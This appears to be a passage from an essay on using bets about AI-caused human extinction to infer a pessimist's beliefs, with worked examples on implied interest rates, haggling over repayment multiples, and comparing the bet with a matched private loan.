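Colbourn's agreement with bruce contains a schedule of this kind, if we treat it as one bet at 1.25 times the advance until July 2026 and another at 1.75 times until January 2028. The implied interest rate is about 18% a year in the first period and 25% in the second. At a discount rate of 5%, the yearly risk rises from about 11% in the first period to 16% in the second, and at 2% it rises from about 14% to 18%. Colbourn might therefore have expected the later period to be more dangerous. But the two men may have chosen 1.25 and 1.75 because they are round numbers, and two quotes are too few to tell.

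A longer schedule would still leave several explanations open. A pessimist might accept 24% interest for the third year because he thinks AI could make him rich enough that year for the debt not to matter. People are also often more impatient about the next few months than about later years. If he is, the first quote overstates his later impatience and hides some of the risk he sees.

He may also be haggling. Colbourn offered on X to repay double after five years, then agreed to repay Grilo double after 3.67 years. If both were his limits, he would have been unwilling to pay anything extra to keep the money for another sixteen months, although he did not think the danger would be over by then. His offer on X must therefore have been below his limit. An organiser could remove the reason to haggle by asking the pessimist for the highest multiple he would repay and then drawing a multiple at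 random. The bet goes ahead at the drawn multiple only if it is no higher than the one he named. His answer can't change the price he pays, so he has no reason to misstate his limit.

Comparing the bet with a private loan would help to separate the pessimist's beliefs from his desire for publicity. The same optimist would privately offer him the same sum for the same period, without mentioning the end of the world. Extinction would cancel this debt too, so the pessimist should be willing to repay the same multiple of the advance under both contracts, however likely he thinks extinction is. If he would repay 2 times the advance in the public bet but only 1.5 times in the private loan, the difference suggests he is willing to pay half the advance for the attention.

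If both contracts are private and the bet lapses when the population falls below a billion, comparing the bet with a matched loan can also measure the pessimist's fear of a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Suppose he would agree to repay 1.4 times the advance on the loan and 1.5 times on the bet. Dividing 1.4 by 1.5 gives 0.93, which implies that he sees about a 7% chance that fewer than a billion people survive, given that anyone does. This probably overstates his fear, because escaping a debt would be worth more than usual to him in a ruined world.

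The stakes should be large enough to make the bettors think carefully, but if repaying would force the pessimist to live on almost nothing for a year, he may refuse the bet even though he thinks the end is likely. A repayment of about a month's income is probably a reasonable compromise.

Observers also need to know whether the pessimist repays. If Colbourn and bruce published a receipt for the July 2026 instalment, it would be good evidence that Colbourn meant to repay when he accepted the terms, and would leave one fewer alternative explanation for his bets. But such evidence can arrive only after the due date, and only if the world survives.

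Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond the choices people actually make. One way would be to ask Anna and Ben what multiple they would accept if they were certain humanity would survive until 2030. Anna would say 2.41, because she is impatient, and Ben would say 1. In the real bet, where the world might end, their limits are 2.54 and 2.5. Dividing the first answer by the second gives the chance of survival each believes in, 0.95 for Anna and 0.4 for Ben. Augenblick and colleagues came close to this by comparing Camping's followers with Adventists who expected no end on a particular date, but they had to assume that the two groups were otherwise alike. Because the question is hypothetical, nobody would lose money by answering it falsely, and anyone who trusts the pessimist to answer honestly could just ask him how likely he thinks the end is.
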